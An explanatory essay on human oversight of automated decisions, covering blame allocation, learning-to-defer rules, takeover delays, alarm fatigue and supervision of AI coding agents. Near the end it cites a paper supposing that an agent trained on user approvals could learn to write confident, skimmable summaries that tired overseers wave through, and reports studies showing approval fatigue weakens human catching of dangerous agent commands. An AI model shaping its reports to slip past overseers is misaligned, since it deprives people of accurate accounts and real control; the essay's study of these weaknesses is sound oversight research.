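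The reply is more convincing if someone can be responsible for a kind of risk without foreseeing the exact accident. Uber may not have been able to predict how its system would classify Herzberg, but it knew that the system was still in development and would make mistakes, which is why it employed an operator. A company also decides how many errors to tolerate. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* warns that people may later treat that margin of error as a fixed property of the machine and blame the machine for any mistake within it.

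A gap in responsibility could remain if everyone took reasonable care and the machine still did something nobody could have anticipated. The same is true of some accidents that involve no AI. In such cases, the law can sometimes make a manufacturer compensate victims without proof of negligence, but this does not settle whether anyone deserves moral blame.

Ordinary people seem to keep looking for responsible humans even when an AI acts by itself. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped safety tests to the hacking story, participants saw the developer as a major cause of the harm. They blamed the user less, but their judgments of the AI hardly changed. This suggests that people can blame a machine and its makers at the same time, though it doesn't settle the philosophical question.

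### Where the machine's share of the fault goes

A jury cannot make software pay damages, so any fault jurors would have assigned to a machine has to be assigned to someone else or to no one. Nguyen and colleagues had mock jurors divide fault twice to see what happens to that fault. Participants could first assign fault to the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that the AI was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault among the other three.

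Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks, 69 assigned the AI some fault in at least one case. The amount of fault they assigned was at most weakly related to how much agency or experience they attributed to everyday AI systems, with correlations of 0.12 and 0.11.

Three participants started with the same division of fault in a case about a leaked manuscript and then went different ways.

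| Division of fault | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First participant, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second participant, without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third participant, without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first participant gave the AI's whole share of the blame to the company. The second increased everyone's share in proportion. The third shifted blame to the victim and the user, and even reduced the company's share.

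Nguyen and colleagues define "blame leakage" as the AI's fault going to someone other than the company, and they measure it in two ways. Under the first, the company should take all of the AI's fault, as an employer may have to for an employee, and leakage occurred in 71 of 97 cases. Under the second, everyone's share may grow in proportion, and leakage occurred in 26 of 95. The second measure gives better evidence that people shift fault onto victims and users, because the first also counts people who kept everyone's relative share the same.

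Even the lower figure may include some ordinary inconsistency. Nobody divided the fault a second time with the AI still available, so the experiment did not measure how much people's answers would have changed anyway. In two of the four stories, the researchers also wrote the company's part so that it did not cause the harm, so giving the AI's share of the fault to the user could be reasonable.

In the invented hospital, the doctor would correspond to the user and the man to the victim. If some jurors shifted part of the software's fault to the doctor, they would blame her more than they first thought she deserved. If they shifted it to the man, perhaps because he had not reported a symptom, his family could receive less compensation.

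### Using the machine to avoid blame

People who expect a machine to take some of the blame may behave differently before anything goes wrong. Awad, Levine and colleagues speculate, without testing the idea, that drivers could learn not to correct a car's mistaken override, so that the machine would be blamed for a crash. They also mention a suspicion, which they did not test either, that some judges rely on risk scores when deciding whom to release before trial, because the scores make them seem less responsible if a released person commits a crime.

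Köbis and colleagues (2025) found that people acted less honestly when they could delegate a task to a machine. This finding applies more directly to a manager who uses decision-support software to disguise favouritism than to a doctor who accepts its recommendation, because the doctor usually isn't trying to cheat anyone.

### Naming a responsible overseer

An organisation might respond by naming one person to oversee each system. The overseer then has a reason to take care, and the people affected know whom to ask for an explanation. But naming an overseer does not by itself give that person more time, information or authority, and the car experiments suggest that a human's presence can reduce the blame placed on the machine and its maker.

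Sometimes an overseer can add almost nothing to a decision. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) analyses a control room where an alert system detects faults much better than the operator does. Given the costs of different mistakes in the example, a rational operator would always obey the alert. The operator then has no causal responsibility, because the machine acting alone would produce the same result. Blaming the operator for following a wrong alert would be unfair, since ignoring alerts would have led to worse results overall.

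The calculation applies to a particular fault and alert system. It doesn't excuse an overseer who ignores something only a person could notice. If the doctor can see the man turning blue while his monitor shows a normal reading, she can add information that the software lacks.

Before naming an overseer, an organisation could therefore ask the path model's questions. It should establish what the person has a duty to prevent, and whether they will be able to prevent it on an ordinary working day. It also needs evidence of what the person could have known when a decision was made. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which concerns people working with groups of drones in emergencies, recommends logs that record both the decision and what the operator could see when approving it.

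Other people need named responsibilities too. In the invented hospital, the doctor could be responsible for her choice between the two patients, a manager for how many recommendations she had to review in a night, and the supplier for the accuracy of the scores. If her screen had never shown the promise made to the man, the log would record that omission, and the hospital would have to explain why it had asked her to approve the decision without that information.

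## Dividing decisions between the machine and the person

Before a hospital can hold a doctor responsible for a decision, it has to settle which decisions reach her and what happens if she doesn't respond. In the invented hospital, every bed recommendation goes to the doctor on duty. Other systems ask a person about only some cases, or act unless the person objects. Researchers have worked out an exact rule for choosing which cases to pass to a person, but it requires counting the mistakes of both the machine and the person.

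### What happens when nobody responds

| Arrangement | What brings the person in | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Every case needs the person's decision | Nobody decides the case |
| Approval | The machine proposes an action | The machine waits |
| Deferral | The machine passes on a hard case | That case waits, while the machine decides the others |
| Veto | The machine announces an action and starts a countdown | The machine acts when time runs out |
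| Workload-based control | The person has capacity to spare | The machine keeps the work or takes over more of it |

Deferral puts a human in the loop only for the cases that the machine passes on. Nobody sees the rest unless someone audits them.

The choice between approval and veto depends on whether a wrong action or a delay would do more harm. Approval suits actions that nobody can undo. A veto suits urgent ones, but it protects people only if the overseer has time to use it. Suppose five proposals reach a doctor at once, each with a two-minute countdown, and she needs a minute to judge each one. She can judge two, and the other three take effect without review.

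A system can also use several triggers. Cheng and Cheng propose involving a person when an action could have a large impact, when the machine's confidence is low, when a case is novel, or when a regulation requires it. A confidence trigger alone would miss high-confidence cases where a mistake would be disastrous. For low-risk actions, their design lets people monitor or audit instead of approving.

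### From the reject option to deferral

The simplest rule for when a machine should hand over a case is Chow's rule. C. K. Chow wrote about it in 1957 in connection with character recognition, and returned to it in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Under the rule, as *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* explains, the machine abstains when its expected loss from answering exceeds a set penalty for abstaining. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.1 for abstaining, the machine answers only when it is at least 90 per cent sure.

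Chow's rule doesn't account for what happens after the machine abstains. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, pointed out that a person usually has to decide the case instead, and that person makes mistakes too. They give the example of software that often misses melanomas without pigment. Under Chow's rule, those cases would go to a doctor, but if the doctor misses even more of them, the software should decide despite its uncertainty. Madras and colleagues called their alternative "learning to defer".

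The deferral rule compares the machine with the person on each case, x. The machine should pass on the case when

M(x) > P(x) + c(x)

Here M(x) is the machine's expected loss on case x, P(x) is the person's, and c(x) is the added loss from asking the person, such as the time it takes them. If every mistake counts as a loss of 1, M(x) and P(x) are the chances that the machine and the person will be wrong. Madras and colleagues show that Chow's rule is the special case in which the person's loss is the same for every x.

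### An invented example

In an invented example, a system handles 1,000 cases, 900 clear and 100 unclear. The machine is wrong on 4 per cent of the clear cases and 30 per cent of the unclear ones. The person is wrong on 10 per cent of each.

| Who decides | Errors on clear cases | Errors on unclear cases | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 36 | 30 | 66 |
| Person alone | 90 | 10 | 100 |
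| Machine decides clear cases, person decides unclear ones | 36 | 10 | 46 |
| The same division, with an overworked person | 36 | 35 | 71 |

The person makes more errors overall than the machine but is still worth asking about the unclear cases, where the machine's error rate is 0.30 and the person's is 0.10. Asking lowers the error rate on these cases by 0.20, so it must cost less than a fifth of what an error costs.

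In the last row, workload has raised the person's error rate on the deferred cases to 35 per cent, so deferral produces five more errors than the machine would make alone. Deferral stops being worthwhile once that rate reaches 30 per cent, even if asking the person has no other drawback.

### Training on records of human decisions

In practice, designers don't know these error rates in advance. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows how to train a system on past cases that record the information available to the machine, the person's decision and the correct answer.

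Their model has one output for each possible answer and an extra one for "defer". For each case, it divides a total score of 1 among these outputs and follows the highest. Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss:

loss = −log q(correct answer) − [person was right] × log q(defer)

Here q is an output's share of the score, and the bracket equals 1 if the person was right and 0 if not. Each −log term shrinks as its share grows, so the model can reduce its loss by giving more of the score to the correct answer. Giving more to "defer" also reduces the loss, but only when the person was right.

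Over many similar cases, the "defer" score comes to reflect how often the person is right. In the invented example, an ideally trained model would score "defer" at 0.47 and its best answer at 0.37 on an unclear case, so it would defer. On a clear case, its best answer would score 0.51, higher than the 0.47 for "defer", so it would decide by itself.

A designer could instead train the machine alone, then compare its estimated reliability with the person's. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can waste the machine's abilities. In their example, a simple model cannot fit two groups of cases at once, but the expert handles one group perfectly. A model trained alone does badly on both groups because it is a compromise between fitting one and fitting the other. If the model is trained with the option to defer to the expert, it can fit the group that the expert finds hard.

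Madras and colleagues tested deferral with simulated decision-makers, some biased or inconsistent, and found that it could still make the whole system more accurate or fairer. The simulations show that the method can exploit known patterns of human error, but they do not show whether real judges or doctors would keep to those patterns once the system was running.

### Queues and tired experts

Early work on deferral mostly treated the person as always available and equally reliable. According to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), most studies still involve one model and one human, with a deferral rule learned in advance from past data. Recent papers account for limits on people's time and changes in their accuracy.

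Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a language model whose uncertain answers join a queue for expert review. Deferring a question takes the expert's time and can also delay every later question. Their rule therefore defers a question only if the expected loss from a wrong answer outweighs the review time and delay combined. The system might send an answer for review when the queue is empty but accept an equally doubtful one when the queue is long.

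They tested this on mathematics problems and medical questions. Taking the queue into account made no difference when experts could clear each question before the next arrived, but was essential when they were slower. They assumed that experts are always right, so their model accounts for the time spent waiting for a busy expert but not for mistakes experts make when busy.

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) address those mistakes in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. In their simulation, each deferred case adds to the person's workload, and accuracy rises briefly as the person warms up and then falls. Deferral becomes a sequential problem because asking for help now makes later help less reliable. A good policy may leave a moderately hard case to the machine so that the person is fresher for a harder one. Designers can also set upper and lower limits on the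 person's share of the work. The paper's method was more accurate than earlier ones when each gave the person the same share. However, the simulated person never recovered during a session, so the study provides little evidence about the value of breaks.

In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) let the person's expected accuracy vary over time. They cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from 82.7 per cent in the early morning to 71.7 per cent in the late morning. Their system learns the usual pattern of such changes and, where possible, checks how the person did on recent cases. As a form of workload-based control, it defers more cases to the person when they are likely to be accurate and keeps more when they are likely to be tired.

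On a simple image-labelling task, Mou and colleagues simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three real people. Their system beat standard deferral by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points. Gains were similar when they replayed those people's actual answers, although the smallest could have been due to chance. In a chest X-ray test, they exaggerated the radiologists' fatigue to make the methods easier to compare, so the improvement there does not reliably indicate how much a hospital would gain.

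None of these tests measured how people react to the system, since even the real answers came from people who had not worked with it. Mou and colleagues also warn that letting the machine take over when it rates the expert as unreliable can reduce human oversight just when the machine is wrong. They want experts to keep the power to override it, and they don't want employers to use the accuracy records to monitor workers.

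*Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences* (2025) describes a learning-to-defer system that hands an expert only parts of a predicted sequence. This saves expert time but does not address decisions that follow one another in a changing situation.

### Where the rule breaks down

An overconfident machine keeps cases that it should hand to a person. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance between errors and abstentions when the machine's probability estimates are wrong. If the machine in the invented example mistook 40 of the 100 unclear cases for clear ones, it would make about 12 errors on them where the person would have made 4, and total errors would rise from 46 to 54.

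The machine may never detect this problem. In the setting Saketos and colleagues study, the system learns whether an answer was right only if an expert reviews it. If it overestimates its accuracy on some type of question, it stops sending those questions for review and gets no evidence that would correct the estimate. They have the system assume the lowest accuracy that is plausible given the evidence so far, so it asks for review more often when it has little evidence. Mou and colleagues describe a similar problem in judging the expert's performance. A system that has stopped deferring to a tired expert gets no evidence that she has recovered, so it may need to send her an occasional case to check.

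People may also perform differently once they see only hard cases. The records used for training usually come from a time when they saw the full mix. After deferral begins, the person usually decides only a small fraction of cases, as *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) notes, and those are the cases that are difficult for the machine. Such cases may take longer and tire the person faster. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue may depend on difficulty, but they left this out of their simulated experts. A hospital would therefore have to measure doctors' error rates again after introducing deferral. Otherwise it might believe it was in the third row of the example when it was in the fourth.

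Some decisions cannot wait for a person. Saketos and colleagues' system has to accept its own answer when the queue is full, however doubtful. A car keeps moving while the driver works out what is happening. Designers of continuous systems therefore need a holding action, such as slowing down or keeping a drug at its current dose, and should count the harm it may cause among the drawbacks of asking a person. If the drawbacks are serious enough, the rule favours letting the machine decide even though the person would decide better.

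The most serious difficulty for moral decisions is that the rule needs an agreed measure of loss, and there is none for the choice between the man and the woman. The hospital could define the correct answer as whatever its doctors decided in the past, but then any prejudice in their decisions would count as correct. The doctors' error rate would also be zero by definition, so the machine could never do better than they did. The rule would become a version of Chow's, in which the machine decides only when its estimated chance of matching the doctors is high or when asking them would be too burdensome.

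Designers can build some moral aims into the loss function. Madras and colleagues add a penalty for differences in error rates between groups of people. Someone still has to choose that definition of fairness and decide how many extra mistakes to accept for it, and they can't settle either question by collecting more data about past cases.

### Whether moral cases should always go to a person

One response is to send every moral case to a person, however accurate the machine is. Xu wants humans to keep the final say partly because AI cannot handle many complex or unfamiliar situations alone. That reason would weaken if machines became more accurate, so a rule that a human must always decide needs another justification.

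One such reason is accountability. A doctor can explain to the man's family why she broke a promise, listen to their objections and answer for her choice, whereas software can only give an explanation that someone else must answer for. A person can also decide that the usual rule doesn't fit the case. Where people disagree about what counts as a good outcome, calling the machine "more accurate" assumes that one side is right.

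The argument against leaving every moral case to the person is that worse decisions harm people. If all 1,000 cases in the invented example counted as moral, and everyone agreed that the errors were errors, leaving them all to the person would cause 54 more errors than deferral, some of which could be deaths. Madras and colleagues add that when a doctor is biased against a group, a less biased model should defer less often on that group's cases. Automatically transferring moral cases to the doctor would instead give the biased doctor more of them.

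Deciding which cases are moral is also hard. A wrong diagnosis can kill someone, so a broad definition would include almost everything a hospital does. The person would face a long queue and might start approving proposals without reading them. A narrow definition would leave many serious choices to the machine, and someone would have to decide which cases it covers.

This dispute depends largely on whether the people affected agree about what counts as a mistake. If they do, as with a missed tumour, it is hard to justify choosing a doctor who misses more tumours just because she is human. If they disagree, as they might about who gets the bed, the machine's accuracy cannot resolve the disagreement, and the case for a human decision is much stronger. Even then, the decision need not belong to whichever doctor is on duty, since her values have no special authority either. The hospital could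 have a committee set the priorities openly and ask the doctor to handle exceptions, while the software still supplies the estimates of survival.

### Moving from in the loop to on the loop

Organisations often begin by having a person approve everything the system produces, then reduce human involvement later. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields such as telecommunications, defence, banking and energy. Nearly all described a human in the loop as the current default, and many expected to move towards a human on the loop. Most of the interviews concerned software development, and the researchers did not measure how reducing human involvement affected safety.

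A consultant on underwater vehicles gave the clearest account of handing over control gradually. His customers want an operator to press a button and let the vehicle complete its mission. He divides that goal into about 250 parts and wants to "incrementally release the human" as confidence grows. Engineers once gave a vehicle more autonomy without first repeating the controlled tests. In a later test, the $5 million vehicle went off course after the third obstacle and triggered its emergency stop. He blamed the skipped tests rather than the autonomy.

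Rules and workload, as well as technical progress, affect how quickly organisations give machines more autonomy. One bank requires a human in the loop for all its AI systems. A defence architect said that national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions, which rules out a human on the loop however capable the technology is. He expected the law to change quickly in a war. Several interviewees said that the amount of AI output to check was growing faster than people's capacity to check it. An organisation in that position may stop approving each action because its staff can't keep up, before it has evidence that the machine is reliable enough.

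Cheng and Cheng suggest using the approval records as evidence. If people repeatedly approve similar actions, those actions may be safe to automate, while frequent overrides may mean that the machine needs tighter limits. But someone who approves every proposal without reading it leaves the same record as someone who checks each one and agrees, so approvals alone do not show that the machine is ready to act by itself.

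## Keeping a person ready to intervene in continuous tasks

A person who watches a machine instead of approving each of its actions has to notice, understand and correct problems while the situation keeps changing. A driver who hesitates for two seconds at motorway speed travels more than 50 metres in that time.

Suppose the woman in the invented hospital gets the bed, and software there adjusts her blood-pressure drug every minute. A nurse sees the woman's pressure falling and spends three minutes working out why. By then the software has changed the dose three times, so the nurse is about to correct a dose the woman is no longer receiving. If the nurse raises the dose just after the software has raised it, the pressure may go too high. If the low pressure has already damaged the woman's kidneys, even the right dose comes too late to prevent that damage.

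The nurse may also be worse at judging the dose than she was before the hospital installed the software. People who have been supervising automation tend to perform worse when they take over than people who were doing the task all along, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop performance problem.

### From automation to a failed takeover

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, gives the classic account of how this happens. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks they can't work out how to automate. These include dealing with the unexpected, often the hardest part of the job.

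Control skills fade without practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. An experienced operator who has only been watching may perform like a beginner again, and then can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from his own clumsy control. His knowledge of the process fades too, because people build and keep such knowledge mainly by acting and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would never acquire those skills.

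Watching is also hard to do well. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this, since they can copy down the readings without taking them in.

Even a skilled and alert operator needs time to learn what a process is doing before taking it over. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over at once has no time to build what psychologists now call situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next.

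Bainbridge assembled this chain from earlier studies and industry experience. Endsley and Kiris tested part of it in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). They gave people a car navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human experts. The program's role ranged from making none of the decisions to making all of them. When it failed, people who had left the decisions to it were slower to decide for themselves, and slower decisions went with poorer situation awareness. These people had registered the basic facts but understood less of what the facts meant for the task. The problem was smaller when people had kept more control. A laboratory session is too short for anyone to lose much skill, so the result is good evidence that watching instead of doing causes trouble even without skill loss.

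*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. As the machine did more of the task, routine performance improved and people's workload tended to fall. When the automation failed, people who had relied on more of it tended to perform worse and have poorer situation awareness. This harm was most likely once the machine moved from analysing information to selecting actions. In the invented hospital, that boundary lies between the risk score and the bed recommendation.

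These experiments mean that a hospital can't judge its software only by the results when it works. They do not show that less automation is safer overall, because if the software rarely fails, the gains when it works may outweigh the worse results when it fails.

### Taking over a moving car

Driving researchers measure takeover time, which usually runs from the car's request to the driver's first braking or steering. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. A car at 100 kilometres an hour covers 75 metres in that time. Drivers took longer if they had been holding a device or doing a visual task. They responded sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had handled a takeover earlier in the experiment, and when the request included a sound or vibration rather than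 only a visual signal.

Drivers can respond quickly but badly, because they can brake or turn the wheel before they understand the road ahead. In *Transition to Manual*, a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to regain steady control of their steering. If a designer allowed three seconds for a takeover because the average driver reacts within that time, the driver would have to take control before being able to drive properly.

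Weaver and DeLucia (2022) combined 51 experiments in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving*, and included measures of takeover quality. Doing another task beforehand made takeovers worse, especially if it competed with driving for the same abilities, such as vision. The evidence that drivers performed worse with less time to take over was weak. Giving them extra information during the takeover made no detectable difference, perhaps because a driver who is short of time can't use it.

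Most of this research takes place in simulators, where participants expect something to happen within the hour. A driver who has not had to intervene for months may be much slower to respond. The car also has to detect when the driver must intervene, and in the Tempe crash the alert came only about 0.2 seconds before impact.

### Sepsis alerts and alarm fatigue

Hospital staff may get a warning in time but ignore it because so many earlier warnings were false. This can happen with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early treatment saves lives, so several companies and hospitals have built software to detect it, but its early signs resemble those of many milder illnesses.

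In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used model sold by the health-records company Epic. They used the records of 38,455 stays at a Michigan hospital system. At the threshold they studied, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays that involved sepsis. An alert raised the estimated chance of sepsis only from about 7 to 12 per cent, so a doctor who paid it little attention was not being unreasonable.

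The results for another system, TREWS, look much better. TREWS prompted clinicians to evaluate each alert. *Prospective, Multi-Site Study of Patient Outcomes after Implementation of the TREWS Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System for Sepsis* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) studied its use in five hospitals. The analysis included 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. Those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had an in-hospital death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the others, after adjusting for how ill the patients were.

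Wong and colleagues measured how well a model picked out patients, whereas Adams and colleagues compared patients who got a fast response with patients who didn't, so the two studies don't establish that TREWS is the better predictor. Clinicians may have responded faster when they were less busy or when the sepsis was easier to recognise and treat, and either could explain some of the difference in deaths.

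Later research suggests that the timing of alerts is even more important. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran and colleagues tested the Epic model using only the predictions it made before clinicians had recognised the sepsis, and found that it did no better than chance. The model had apparently been picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as the tests they ordered, and a warning based on those signs only repeats what the doctors suspect.

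The best evidence that alerts can help comes from a randomised trial of a much simpler system. Arabi and colleagues (2025), in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, introduced alerts in a random order across 45 wards in Saudi Arabia. The alerts followed a basic rule about breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state. After statistical adjustment, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was about 15 per cent lower with the alerts. Alerts can therefore help without a sophisticated model, provided that they reach someone who can still act on them.

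Alarm fatigue is the tendency to stop responding to alarms after hearing too many that needed no action. *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue* (Ancker and colleagues, 2017) reports this pattern in the records of 112 primary care clinicians. For each additional reminder in a visit, clinicians became about 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats. In a hospital, false alarms can therefore make staff less likely to respond to true ones, even if the software's accuracy stays the same.

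### Colonoscopy after doctors had used AI

Software that works well may weaken the skills of the people who use it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Four Polish centres had introduced software that points out possible growths on the screen, but their doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with those from the three months after.

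Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the 795 earlier examinations and in 22.4 per cent of the 648 later ones. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the drop is surprisingly large for three months.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, so some other change may explain the drop in unaided detection. The centres were also busier in the later period, with 1,382 examinations including those with AI, and tired or hurried doctors find fewer growths. The AI-assisted examinations found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of cases, also below the earlier unaided rate. If only unaided skill had changed, the software should have made up for more of the loss. A different mix of patients or a heavier workload would explain both low rates, but so would a general decline in doctors' attention.

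Even if the software did cause the drop, the doctors may have kept their skill but got used to waiting for a marker on the screen, and so searched less carefully without one. That habit might disappear once someone points it out, whereas a lost skill needs retraining. To tell the two apart, researchers could randomly assign some doctors to use the software and test everyone regularly on the same recorded examinations.

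### Watching software agents

Software agents are programs that plan and carry out many steps towards a goal, such as editing files and running commands. They produce plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so their overseers rarely have the kind of display Bainbridge described, on which little happens.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that overseeing agents weakens the abilities people need to do it. Users who have to approve one request after another stop paying attention, and because they do less of the work themselves, they understand it less. If a company then trains the agent on users' approvals, the agent may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people approve.

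This is a position paper with no new data. Much of its evidence on lost ability comes from people who used AI for their own work, such as writing essays, and nobody has yet shown the training problem in a deployed agent. To the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, Mitchell and her co-authors reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise as a plan unfolds. This is a good reason to expect adapting to be harder, but some users seem to be changing how they supervise.

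Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses the use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (a turn is one stretch of its work), compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step to monitoring the agent and intervening when something goes wrong.

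The figures are consistent with that interpretation but do not prove it. Someone who no longer approves actions in advance has to interrupt to correct anything, so interruptions could rise even if people were watching less closely. Only 32 per cent of interruptions were to correct the agent or supply missing technical information, and 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The analysis covered only accounts opened after mid-September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by early 2026 was a very heavy user and may have supervised differently from the start.

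The agent can also defer to a person by asking for help. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic concedes that Claude Code may not have been stopping at the right moments.

A later experiment, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), tested whether people catch dangerous actions. A research company hired 1,053 testers to work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Anthropic ran the same commands through its "auto mode", an automated check that blocks actions it classes as risky. The published totals imply the following overlap.

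| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, while the automated check caught 89 per cent. Testers caught about 17 per cent early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with approval fatigue. If Anthropic had combined the two safeguards and the testers had behaved the same way, the number caught would have risen only from 937 to 943, so giving users the final say would have had almost no effect on safety.

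This result may not generalise. The testers worked in an artificial environment, where a mistake could not destroy anything of theirs. Anthropic was also defending a change to its own product, and no independent group has repeated the experiment. OpenAI has adopted a similar approach. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that sessions with an automated reviewer stop for human approval about 200 times less often.

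The kind of decision people review may matter as much as how often they review one. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 3 per cent of requests to perform single actions but 39 per cent of proposed plans. Users see a plan before the work starts, when they have time to think and can still change the direction of the whole task. But they often reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, so the 39 per cent figure doesn't show that they are good at spotting dangerous plans.

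Interviews suggest that experienced developers already spread their supervision over the whole task. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers set limits before giving the agent a task, planned with it, watched it work and reviewed the result. They also took shortcuts, such as treating code as correct if it passed its tests. This saves time, but an agent can produce code that passes the tests and still doesn't work.

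### Alarms and displays that people can use

Since people can't watch for rare events indefinitely, Bainbridge recommended automatic alarms, including alarms that signal when another alarm has failed. She also warned that too many flashing red lights would confuse operators more than help them.

A hospital could grade its alarms by urgency. The software might page a doctor only when a patient needs attention within minutes, and put less urgent warnings on a list that she reads every hour. Grading makes false alarms less disruptive, which should slow the growth of alarm fatigue if Ancker and colleagues' findings apply. It doesn't make the predictions more accurate, though, and a true case may still end up on the hourly list. Removing repeated alerts for the same problem is even simpler.

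To give an early warning, the machine must also show problems that it is still able to contain. Bainbridge pointed out that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it. If the woman in intensive care is bleeding internally, the software may keep her blood pressure normal by repeatedly raising the dose. A nurse who sees only the pressure will think the patient is fine until the drug stops working. A display that also showed the dose, with an alarm for any unusual rise, could warn the nurse much sooner.

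For the same reason, Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously" instead of getting gradually worse. Engineers often prefer a gradual decline because it does less damage than an abrupt stop. A designer can satisfy both aims by letting performance fall gradually while making sure the person can see it falling.

People also need to know what the machine can perceive. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) gives the example of a self-parking car that is about to roll over the soil around a tree. The driver can stop the car without knowing why it is heading there. But she can better predict what it will do next time if she knows whether it lacks a suitable sensor, has a dirty camera or has misread the data.

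Bainbridge argued that operators won't look at even a good display if the system almost never fails. She thought that if a person has to check each decision, the machine must decide by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. Checking can also add to the work. In an experiment she cited, operators performed worse with computer help because they made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer's as well.

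### Keeping skills and attention alive

Bainbridge's simplest proposal for preserving skill was to let operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift. Where that is impractical, they can practise on a simulator, but it has to be very realistic to teach fast reactions. Drivers respond sooner when they have already taken over once, which suggests that practice helps, at least within a single experiment. This finding doesn't show how long the benefit lasts or how much practice a driver needs.

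Practicing without the software is less attractive when mistakes hurt someone. If a doctor stays in practice by examining every tenth patient without it, those patients may face a higher risk of a missed growth for the benefit of later patients. Practicing detection on recorded examinations would avoid this trade-off, but recordings can't train a doctor to handle the camera.

Simulators also can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies instead of specific responses. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions run out. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least experience of dealing with problems. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends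 her idea of irony, a solution that makes the problem worse, to training, procedures and design. For example, a hospital that added a mandatory procedure after every missed alarm could leave its nurses with less time to look at patients.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular work without AI. The advantage of these measures is that they don't depend on people noticing their own fatigue. The paper also suggests planting known errors to check whether overseers catch them, and giving those who don't a break or retraining.

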